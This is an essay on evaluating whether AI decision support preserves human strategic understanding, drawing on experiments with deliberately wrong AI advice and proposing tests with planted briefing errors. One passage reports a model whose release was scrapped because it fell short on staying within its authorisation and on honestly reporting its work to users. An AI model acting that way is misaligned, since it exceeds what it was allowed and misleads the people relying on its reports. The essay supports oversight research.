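# Measuring whether AI decision support preserves human strategic understanding

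## What is strategic understanding, and why does a good decision not prove it?

AI decision support is any output of an AI system, such as a briefing, options paper, recommendation or dialogue, that informs a decision a human formally makes. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) describes growing interest in language models (AI systems that read and write text) for analysis, planning and decision support in military and diplomatic work. A person still signs the decision, but may understand it well or poorly. Strategic understanding is a grasp of the aims, options, premises and causal links behind a decision, good enough to say what would change the decision.

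Testing whether AI support preserves that understanding requires a way to measure it. How well decisions turn out is a poor measure, especially for the large, rare decisions where understanding seems to matter most.

Take an invented safety board at a company that develops AI models. Its seven members meet four times a year to decide whether to release a new model, and they decide on a briefing that another AI has written. This quarter the AI recommends release to all customers. The alternatives are release to a small group of vetted customers, or a pause. The recommendation rests on four premises:

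- The model scored below the company's limit on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The test drew out everything the model can do.
- The company's filters stop nearly all harmful requests.
- If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw the model within hours.

All seven members read the briefing and vote for release. The vote alone does not show whether any of them could identify which of the four premises the decision depends on.

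Companies do face choices of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems explains that the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about the work it had done. There is no evidence that AI advice shaped this decision, but the case is useful because somebody had to weigh the model's improvements against its shortcomings.

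### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

The definition above leans on an idea from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation should do more than show that an event was to be expected. It should also show how the event would have differed if the conditions had differed, and so place it within a "space of alternative possibilities". His example derives the strength of an electric field. The textbook formula for the field at distance $r$ from a long straight wire, with charge $\lambda$ on each metre of its length, makes the point:

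$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

In the formula, $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant of nature. Someone who has memorised the field strength at one spot knows a fact, while someone who can use the formula can also work out that the field halves at twice the distance and doubles with twice the charge.

Hitchcock and Woodward add that the change imagined in such a question must come from an idealised intervention, one that affects the outcome only through the factor being changed. To test a board this way, an evaluator can keep the model and the filters as they are and ask members to suppose only that the testers misread the score and the true figure lies above the limit. Only that premise changes, so a changed vote can only be a response to it. "What if the model had scored above the limit?" is a poor question, because a member may picture a more capable model, against which the filters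 might also fail.

The worry about AI advice is about what people understand, and a debate in moral philosophy helps explain what that involves. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses why it seems odd, perhaps wrong, to take another person's word on a moral question. One possible answer is that people ought to gain and use understanding of their own. On this view, to understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and draw a suitably different conclusion when the reasons are different. Knowledge passes easily from one person to another. A board member can learn that release is safe, and even that it is safe because the filters work, simply by believing the briefing, but believing it does not give them these abilities.

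Some philosophers reject this contrast and treat understanding why as a form of knowledge. The dispute matters little for measurement, because a tester can observe the abilities in either case.

One more distinction does matter. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, separates understanding why something is so from understanding how it bears on what to do. A member of the safety board might be an expert on filters, able to explain exactly how they catch a harmful request, and still have no idea whether the release depends on them. That member has technical understanding and lacks the strategic kind. A colleague who knows much less about filters might see that a slower withdrawal would turn the right choice into a release to vetted customers only, while a slightly leakier filter would change nothing. (Knowing what would *not* change the decision is half of the skill, and an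 easy half to forget when writing test questions.)

### Why results cannot serve as the test

Whether the board releases the model or pauses, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The same is true of OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Because the successor is a different model, its record cannot show what GPT-6.1 would have done if customers had used it.

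Pozniak and Sania find the same obstacle in foreign policy, along with two others. The effects of a diplomatic decision may unfold over years and be hard to attribute to any single choice. The parties also pursue several aims at once, such as security, legitimacy and economic advantage, so defining success is partly political. Pozniak and Sania write about evaluating the AI systems that states use, not the people who use them, but the difficulty also applies to evaluating people. Whether a release that earned a lot of money and caused modest harm counts as a success depends on who is judging it.

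A rash decision can also turn out well by luck. Suppose half of all boards are careful and release models with a 2% chance of a serious incident, while the other half are rash and release models with a 10% chance. If a release goes by without incident, the probability that a careful board made it rises only from 50% to about 52%.

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{no incident}) = \frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.90} \approx 0.52$$

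The probability has risen only from 50% to 52%. An incident would have been stronger evidence, raising the probability of a rash board to 83%, but most rash releases do not cause one. These numbers are made up, but the pattern holds wherever bad outcomes are rare even after bad decisions.

People do not discount luck in this way when they judge each other. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the person rating it already knows everything the decider knew. In the classic experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision on a scale from −3 to 3. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. When the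 operation succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the man died, it was −0.05. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students gave the higher rating to the success 44.3% of the time and to the failure 9.3% of the time. (The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would tend to hide the effect.)

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described, so a further experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, with ratings from −30 to 30. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. When he gambled, the students rated his decision at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although only the spin of the wheel differed. The outcome of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the certain $200, they rated him at 15.1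 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So even if a safety board could somehow learn how the rejected option would have turned out, that knowledge would also bias its judgment.

In a later experiment, again with medical cases, Baron and Hershey found a small bias, 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, even among people who agreed that outcomes should not count. Both experiments used small groups of students, who judged written cases about strangers. But in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants, under a preregistered plan, and again found that outcomes swayed the ratings.

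Results are still useful evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome is fair evidence when the person judging a decision does not know what the decider knew, because a disaster may then be a sign that the decider ignored warnings. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds over a series of similar decisions, though a board that decides four times a year probably makes too few to learn much this way.

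Even if we could know after each meeting whether the board had chosen correctly, its share of correct decisions would not measure its understanding, because the board might be copying the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, seven people who approve whatever it recommends are also right 90% of the time. Seven people who understand the issues and reach their own view might be right 80% of the time, so they would rank below the copiers on decision quality.

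*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) describes a hypothetical classroom case with the same structure. A physics teacher uses an AI assistant to set drills on Newton's third law and asks for at least 80% accuracy. A student scores 85%, but in class he cannot explain why the forces are equal and opposite, and after drills about collisions he cannot apply the law to a swimmer. The teacher had assumed that a student who did well on the drills could use the idea elsewhere, and nobody had checked. Inferring that a board has understanding from its record of good decisions is the same mistake, with higher stakes.

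### Judging a decision when it is made

Jain argues that when people disagree about a decision's aims, feedback comes late and the decision is hard to reverse, we should judge it by the premises and standards of evidence that justify it at the time, rather than wait for results. He calls this practice premise governance.

In outline, the system treats a premise as load-bearing if the choice of action depends on whether it is true. Each premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected, and it becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a threshold the human expert has set. The action may go ahead only if every load-bearing premise is committed. The expert can override this rule, but the system then logs the risk. When something contradicts a premise, the repair depends on the type of premise. Conflicts over goals call for reframing the goals, doubtful causal beliefs for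 investigation, and disputed rules of evidence for negotiation.

On the safety board, the premise that the test drew out everything the model can do might begin as a draft. An engineer then reports that the model scores higher when it has more time per task, so the premise becomes contested and the release waits. The members see a short summary of the premise in doubt, the evidence against it, what changes if it is false, and one or two ways forward, such as a longer test or a release to vetted customers only. Asking what changes if the premise is false is one of Woodward's what-if questions.

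This addresses the problem of luck, provided the judges record their verdict before they know the outcome. A later verdict is less reliable because people are bad at ignoring outcomes, even when they try. The approach also fits the advice of Pozniak and Sania, who want evaluators of AI in foreign policy to check the process step by step instead of trying to verify outcomes afterward. It is only a proposal, though. Jain makes testable predictions, including that people would accept and override AI advice more appropriately, but reports no experiment.

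A bigger problem here is that premise governance does not deal with copying. In the design, the AI proposes premises, tracks how they depend on each other and raises challenges, while the expert sets goals and standards and makes the final commitment. This division of labour is sensible for getting decisions right, but the file could be immaculate, with every premise committed and every piece of evidence linked, even if the seven people who approved it could not reconstruct any of it. A good record of premises shows that the decision was well founded, but to learn whether the deciders understood it, someone has to question them without the AI or its text at hand.

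### Does understanding matter if the advice is better?

Perhaps the seven members do not need to understand. If the AI's judgment is better than theirs, it might be rational to follow it, and the time they spend on understanding is wasted.

The arithmetic behind this is stronger than it may look. Keep the figures from before, with the AI right 90% of the time and the board, on its own, 80%, and suppose that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they will disagree in 26% of cases. The board is right in 8% and the AI in 18%. So a board that overrides the AI whenever it disagrees will be wrong in more than two out of three of its overrides. A meta-analysis of 2024 by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Jain cites, gives the worry some empirical weight: combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision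 tasks. (The comparison is with whichever of the two was better, so it is no proof that the AI should decide by itself.)

Defenders of deference can add that leaders have always relied on work done by others. A minister signs a budget that hundreds of officials assembled, and nobody expects her to rebuild the tax forecast. If limited understanding was acceptable when the advisers were human, it is odd to start objecting when the adviser is a machine.

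The first objection to this is accountability. People harmed by a release can demand the board's reasons, and "the AI recommended it" is not a reason for the release. One reply is that a board can answer for its choice of adviser, as a hospital's directors answer for the surgeons they hire without knowing how to operate. That is fair, but it depends on the board having good evidence that the adviser is reliable.

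Value choices are harder to hand over. How much risk to strangers a company may accept for the sake of a useful product is a moral question, and Hills surveys possible reasons not to defer on such questions: there may be no moral knowledge for an adviser to pass on, testimony may be unable to pass it on, people may have reason to rely on their own understanding, or deferring may damage their character. These reasons don't prevent the board from deferring on the cyberattack score, which is a matter of fact, and they don't rule out all advice on values. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes testimony that the hearer merely defers to from cooperative testimony, to which the hearer contributes, and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. By that standard, a board member who argues with the AI for an hour may understand more afterwards,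 depending on what the member contributes to the discussion.

The need to notice a failing adviser seems to settle the matter, at least for boards like this one. Deferring to an adviser is rational when its reliability is known, but the 90% figure would be hard to establish. The unseen alternative, the luck and the dispute over what counts as success make it as hard to grade the AI by its results as to grade the board. Surgeons have a record of thousands of operations. An AI that advises on a few releases a year has no record of comparable size on release decisions, and if it starts to go wrong, no run of bad results will expose it in time. Someone therefore has to see that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow, and that takes understanding. A board that overrides only when it has found a false premise is also no longer overriding at random, which changes the arithmetic.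 Experiments are needed to measure how often people manage this when the advice is wrong.

People can still reasonably defer to AI for much of the work. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking foreign-policy work into bounded tasks that evaluators can check separately, and leaving people to put the pieces together. A safety board could divide its work the same way. Testers can measure how accurately an AI summarises test reports, and where it does this well, board members can reasonably trust the summaries. The members still have to understand for themselves how the pieces combine into a decision, how much risk is acceptable, and which premise would reverse the vote if it proved false.

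### Which baseline is fair

To judge whether AI support preserves understanding, testers need a baseline to compare AI-supported performance with. The two serious candidates are how the members perform when they work alone from the raw documents and how they perform when they read a briefing by human staff.

Almost no real board has ever worked without help, though that condition is appealingly clean and easy to arrange. Members who must dig through a thousand pages of test results alone might understand them deeply or be overwhelmed. In either case, comparing them with members who use an AI would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of having any help at all.

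The staff briefing is the fairer baseline because it is what the AI replaces. The argument about ministers and their officials is correct on this point, because a test should not demand that an AI-supported board understand more deeply than staff-supported boards ever did. For a clean comparison, the staff and the AI should work from the same documents and write to the same length, and board members should have the same time to read and the same chance to ask questions. The staff must also write without AI, since otherwise the test would compare one AI briefing with another.

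Matching staff is not enough by itself, though, because if members who read a staff briefing understand very little, an AI that does no worse has preserved very little. The comparison also needs a minimum standard, which can be drawn from the definition of strategic understanding. However well the baseline group does, a member should be able to name at least one premise that would change the vote if it proved false, and say what the vote would become. A group that works alone is still worth including if testers have the resources, to check how much members understand without help.

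With the staff briefing as the main comparison, there are five ways to look for understanding that a good result would not reveal:

- Testers can give people AI advice that is deliberately wrong and measure how good their decisions remain.
- They can put planted errors into an AI briefing, mistakes that the testers know about and the reader does not, and count how many the reader finds.
- They can take the AI and its text away and ask people to explain a decision and defend it unaided.
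- They can check whether reliance is calibrated, which means that people follow the AI's advice when it deserves to be followed and override it when it does not.
- They can repeat a test of understanding over months of use and see whether the scores rise or fall.

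## How well do people decide when the AI is deliberately wrong?

A board that copies its AI will vote the same way as a board that agrees with it for good reasons, until the AI gives bad advice. To test for this difference, an experimenter takes questions with known answers and randomly assigns each one right or wrong AI advice. One group answers with the advice, and another answers the same questions with no AI. The experimenter then compares accuracy without AI ($A$), with right advice ($R$) and with wrong advice ($W$).

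Choosing at random which questions the AI gets wrong matters because an AI's natural errors tend to fall on hard questions, which people do badly on anyway. With a random choice, only the advice can explain a consistent difference between $R$ and $W$, so that difference measures dependence on the AI. It would be zero for someone who ignored the AI and 100 points for someone who copied every answer.

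### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each invite a quick, wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

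Participants with access to AI saw a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale each time. Study 1 had 359 participants in a university laboratory, and the 121 who worked without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

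Participants opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles, so both averages include many answers given without seeing the advice. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they were only somewhat able to tell the two apart.

In Study 2, which had 485 participants, regular users (those who opened the chat at least twice) solved 80.0% of puzzles with right advice and 20.4% with wrong advice when there was no time limit. Participants who opened it at most once showed no reliable difference between right and wrong advice. People chose how much to use the chat, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered the regular users' rates to 71.3% with right advice and 12.1% with wrong advice.

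Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among participants who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. On a board, members misled by the AI would tell the chair they were comfortable with the decision, so the chair would lose a useful warning sign.

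### Dependence is not the same as harm

It would be easy to read the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% as proof that people are better off without the AI. The same experiment shows why this is a mistake. If the AI is right with probability $p$, average accuracy with access to it is $pR + (1-p)W$. This is higher than accuracy alone when

$$p > \frac{A - W}{R - W} = \frac{45.8 - 31.5}{71.0 - 31.5} = \frac{14.3}{39.5} \approx 0.36$$

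Right advice raises accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 14.3, so access to the AI improves average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, and its users averaged about 51%, better than the people who worked alone. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same effects would bring the average to 67%. The experiment shows how much people's answers depend on the AI, but it doesn't show that access makes them less accurate overall.

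The calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which might be reasonable for puzzles but is doubtful for a safety board. Suppose that each mistake caused by wrong advice costs ten times as much as each mistake prevented by right advice. The break-even point then rises from 36% to 85%:

$$p > \frac{10 \times 14.3}{25.2 + 10 \times 14.3} \approx 0.85$$

Study 3 shows that the break-even point also depends on how well people do by themselves. Shaw and Nave gave some of the study's 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a 20-dollar lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong advice they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice.

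| Shaw and Nave's participants | Alone | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gap | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 39.5 points | 36% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 37.8 points | 31% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 35.5 points | 53% |

Incentives and feedback improved every score, but they hardly narrowed the gap. They also raised accuracy alone more than accuracy with wrong advice, so the loss from wrong advice grew from 11.7 points to 18.7. People who are trying hard have more to lose from a bad adviser, because they would have solved more of the puzzles without it. (The figures for working alone in Study 3 come from a single puzzle per participant, so the 53% is rough.)

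This casts doubt on the hope that leaders will be safe because they are capable and take their work seriously. They might resist bad advice more often than the average participant and still lose more to it. The treatment that helped in Study 3 also combined incentives with immediate feedback. Board members have strong incentives, but they don't learn within seconds of a vote whether they were right.

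### Physicians with flawed recommendations

Physicians are a better model of a board than people solving puzzles, because they can check the AI against their own professional knowledge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, run by a team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including practice in critically evaluating its output.

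Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians had error-free recommendations, while the other half had recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately added to three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the raw drop on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

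In *Trust or Verify?*, the plan for the trial, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) give points for up to three plausible diagnoses, findings that support or oppose each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. This comes closer to measuring strategic understanding than scoring only the final choice would, since a physician who can list the evidence against a diagnosis has begun to say what would change it. However, the physicians wrote their answers with ChatGPT's recommendations available, so some of the reasoning that earned points may have been ChatGPT's.

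The trial also had no group that worked without AI. It can show that physicians' scores depended on the quality of the advice, but not whether they would have done better without it, and it gives no break-even point. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that does make this comparison. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, and incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Shaw and Nave found the same pattern with puzzles.

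*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure to test whether presenting AI recommendations differently helps physicians. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult the same recommendations, which contained serious errors in three of six vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

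An organisation could compare two formats for its AI briefings in the same way, without settling whether AI support is good or bad overall. But a higher score may not mean better understanding. A physician who rejects a recommendation because the light is red has moved some of their dependence from one AI to three others. The lights may also work better in the trial than in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in one set of recommendations, where the three other models had a good chance of catching them. If all the models shared a mistaken belief, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

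### Nobody uses an AI that is wrong half the time

In both Lahore trials and in Shaw and Nave's experiments, about half of the advice that could mislead people was wrong. An AI in everyday use that was wrong this often would soon lose its users, and people might respond quite differently to an adviser that is rarely wrong. The break-even calculation is open to this objection because it assumes that $R$ and $W$ stay the same as $p$ changes.

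The most likely change, though, is that accuracy on the rare wrong advice falls even lower, because people who have seen an adviser succeed repeatedly have less reason to check it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that built up trust in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

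Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was wrong in 24% of cases over the whole session, a lower rate than in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, yet the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers showed larger accuracy gaps than that study's participants. The tasks are too different to attribute this to the error rate, and the results may not apply to an AI that is wrong once in 50 cases. Testing the effect of the error rate would require varying it while keeping the task the same.

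Low error rates also make testing take longer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, each board member has to work through 60 vignettes for an evaluator to see how they respond to three pieces of wrong advice. Evaluators therefore have to compromise, and the radiology experiment suggests they could sensibly start with a run of sound advice and then mix in a minority of bad advice.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

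A board can also decline to decide. It can ask for a longer test, or say that the file does not support any conclusion yet. Most experiments on AI advice count only right and wrong answers, so they don't measure whether the AI makes people less willing to decline.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

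In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A replication found 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and participants with no money at stake declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments that measured correctness, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Where the researchers also asked about confidence, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

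Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only when they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third of the four numbered studies, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, people without AI answered 27% correctly and declined 41%, so the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI answered 16% correctly and declined only 8%, so their average loss would have been about 36 cents.

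Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This conclusion seems too quick, because the participants did not know that the AI was unreliable on film details. Someone who has found chatbots mostly right about facts is not foolish to trust one here, and calling that trust irrational because the answers turned out wrong would come close to outcome bias.

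The payments provide better evidence that people were holding back their own judgment. Participants learned nothing new about the AI from the payments, yet those who stood to lose money consulted it less often, an average of 4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3, and answered 16% of the questions correctly instead of 11%. In that study, the payments made no difference to how often people without AI answered correctly. So at least some participants doubted the AI but acted on those doubts only when mistakes cost them money.

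The experiments lack a group with right advice, so they can't be used to calculate the gap $R - W$ or a break-even point. It is also untested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, answering more often would be partly a good thing. Remembering a turtle is also very different from weighing a release, and the paper has not yet passed peer review, according to an IBM Think interview with Capraro.

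In that interview, Capraro says that people usually move only part of the way toward a human adviser's opinion, while his participants seemed to hand over the judgment altogether. If he is right, the difference matters a great deal when AI support is being compared with a staff briefing. But he is comparing his experiments with other people's. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test a human adviser, and neither did Shaw and Nave or the Lahore team, so readers of a mistaken staff briefing might go wrong just as often. An evaluator could test this by giving two groups the same flawed text and telling one that staff wrote it and the other that an AI did.

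Test designers should offer "the file does not settle this" as an answer to each vignette and count it separately, because a member who asks for more evidence after bad advice has done much better than one who votes for the bad option.

### A business strategy case

Puzzles, diagnoses and film trivia have a ground truth, meaning a right answer that the experimenter knows independently, but strategy mostly doesn't. The closest experiment to a strategic decision is in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which studied 758 people from Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The experiment is now dated, since it used GPT-4 and its results were first released in 2023.

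*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School, 2026) gives the results of an experiment in which consultants had to settle a question of brand strategy from a spreadsheet and interview notes. Senior people at their firm helped to design the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong by itself, without anyone tampering with its advice. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts for it.

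On another set of 18 tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the work, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. Access to AI therefore helped on one kind of work and hurt on another, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the consultants could not easily tell in advance which kind they were facing. But the experiment does not cleanly measure dependence, because nobody saw correct advice on the brand case.

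GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well read the interview notes correctly, so the 2023 figures tell us little about how often AI misleads consultants today. Later experiments partly avoid this problem by inserting errors on purpose, which makes the results depend much less on how good the model is. Shaw and Nave and the Lahore team both found that people still followed the newer GPT-4o when it was wrong, but neither used a strategy task.

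None of these subjects were leaders either. The consultants come closest, since they were carefully selected professionals doing work much like their own. Training did not obviously protect them or the physicians in Lahore. Experience helped the radiologists, but the most experienced still lost more than 36 points when the suggestion was wrong. Board members also lack experience with many of the questions they face. Someone who joined a safety board for their knowledge of law or finance is a beginner at tests of cyberattacks.

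A better reason to expect more of leaders is that they decide in groups. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot overrode wrong advice about one time in five. If seven board members each had that chance of spotting a bad recommendation, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

$$1 - 0.8^7 \approx 0.79$$

That is a large improvement on one in five, but it is an optimistic estimate. Members who read the same persuasive briefing will tend to miss the same things, and the one who notices an error still has to convince six confident colleagues. An evaluator should therefore record each member's vote before and after the discussion. Comparing the votes would show whether members who noticed the error persuaded the others or gave in to them.

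### Building a case with a demonstrably bad option

Experts may never agree on the best strategy, but they can often agree that one option is bad, and the test requires only that agreement. Economists call an option dominated when another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. People can agree that choosing a dominated option is a mistake even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

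Suppose the safety board can send a new model to 200 vetted customers in two ways. It can keep the model on the company's own servers and let the customers use it over the internet, or it can give each of them a copy to run on their own computers. It can also pause. The evaluator's answer key might look like this:

| Option | Revenue this year | Customers with access | Can the company withdraw the model? |
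|---|---|---|---|
| Release on the company's servers | 40 million dollars | 200 | Yes, within two hours |
| Release as copies | 40 million dollars | 200 | No |
| Pause | None | None | Nothing to withdraw |

A cautious member may prefer the pause, and a more commercial one may prefer the release on the company's servers. The test does not score the choice between these two. Releasing copies brings in the same money from the same customers as the server release but removes the company's only remedy if something goes wrong, so it is the bad option however a member weighs revenue against safety.

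Board members never see this table. As in the consultants' case, the decisive fact should be in a different document from the most prominent one. The file could give revenue on its first page and mention in a technical annex that the company has no means of recalling a copy. The evaluator then writes two AI briefings of the same length and tone. One recommends keeping the model on the company's servers because the company can then withdraw it quickly. The other recommends releasing copies and falsely claims that these can also be withdrawn quickly. Members are randomly assigned to read one of the two briefings, and a comparison group gets the file alone or with a briefing written by human staff.

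The evaluator first has to rule out any good reason for choosing the bad option. A member might favour copies because customers like to keep their data at home, or because the company would save on computing costs, so the file must state that the customers have no preference and that the costs are equal. A few specialists should then study the whole file, without the briefings, and try to defend the bad option. If one of them succeeds, the evaluator has to fix the vignette or drop it.

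The unaided group's score is another check on the case. Someone who picks one of the three options at random will avoid the bad one two times out of three, so an unaided score near 67% suggests that the case is too hard or that nobody found the annex. A score near 100% is fine here, because any drop under wrong advice is then easy to see.

A single vignette would also reward blanket suspicion. A member who distrusts every recommendation could vote for a pause each time and never choose copies. In some vignettes, therefore, the pause should be the bad option, for example because the new model repairs a security flaw in one that customers already use and the file shows that releasing it adds no new risk. The AI should also be right in most of the cases, for the reasons the radiologists' experiment suggests. (Giving real leaders false advice raises ethical problems too, which depend on what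 they have agreed to beforehand.)

Vignettes like these are easier than most real decisions, where bad advice is more likely to misjudge a risk or neglect an aim than to recommend a plainly worse option. Failure is therefore more informative than success. A member who follows the AI's advice to hand out copies has missed a premise that should have reversed the vote. One who rejects that advice may have understood the annex or may just dislike the sound of handing out copies, and the vote doesn't show which.

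## Can decision-makers find errors planted in an AI briefing?

To learn what a board member noticed, and not only how they voted, a tester can give them an AI briefing with a known number of planted errors, together with the file behind it. The member marks every statement that seems wrong, and the tester scores the marks statement by statement. The physicians in Lahore also worked with planted errors, but the researchers scored their diagnoses and did not ask them to identify the errors.

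A member who judges 20 numbered statements in a briefing gives the tester 20 answers, instead of the single answer a vote would give. The marks also show where the member saw a problem. For example, someone who rejects the release of copies only because it sounds risky will probably not mark the false claim about withdrawing them.

### What can be wrong in a briefing

A briefing on a strategic decision can go wrong in at least five ways. These examples are mistakes that a tester might plant in the safety board's briefing:

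| Kind of error | Example | What the answer key relies on |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "The model scored 31% on the cyberattack test." (The file gives 41%, and the limit is 35%.) | The test report |
| Invalid inference | "Every earlier model above the limit caused an incident. This one is below it, so it will not cause one." | Logic |
| Unsupported causal claim | "The new filters caused last year's fall in incidents." (The file shows only that the fall came after the filters.) | The lack of evidence in the file |
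| Omitted option | The briefing compares full release with a pause and leaves out release to vetted customers. | The options in the file |
| Misstated objective | "The board's task is to find the earliest possible release date." | The board's written mandate |

False facts are the easiest errors to plant and score. With an invalid inference, the facts may all be true, and the new model may even turn out to be harmless. Only the step to the conclusion is wrong, so testers have to decide in advance to count marks on the conclusion but not marks on the facts. An unsupported causal claim may also be true, and a member who knows the company well might have good reasons to believe it. The instructions therefore need to define an error as anything the file does not support.

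When the planted error is an omitted option, members have no sentence to mark, so testers have to ask them what is missing. But a member who proposes ten extra options is likely to name the right one by chance. To correct for this, testers can give half of the members a complete briefing and count how often those members claim that a serious option is missing.

A misstated objective is probably the hardest planted error to score, because the answer key needs a statement of aims that every board member accepts, and boards often leave their aims vague or disagree about them. But a grasp of aims and options is part of strategic understanding, so a test that includes only easily scored errors will mostly measure fact-checking.

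Errors also differ in how much they matter. A member might find a wrong date and a misspelled name but miss the false test score that should have stopped the release. Testers should score errors in load-bearing premises separately, and for each mark they can ask whether correcting the statement would change the vote. (They also need a rule for knock-on errors. If the false score leads to a false conclusion three pages later, a member who marks either one has found the problem and should get credit once.)

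### Catching errors without marking everything

A member who marks every statement as an error will catch all the planted ones, so the number caught is not enough to judge how well a member reads. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures people's ability to tell errors from sound statements separately from their willingness to mark statements as errors.

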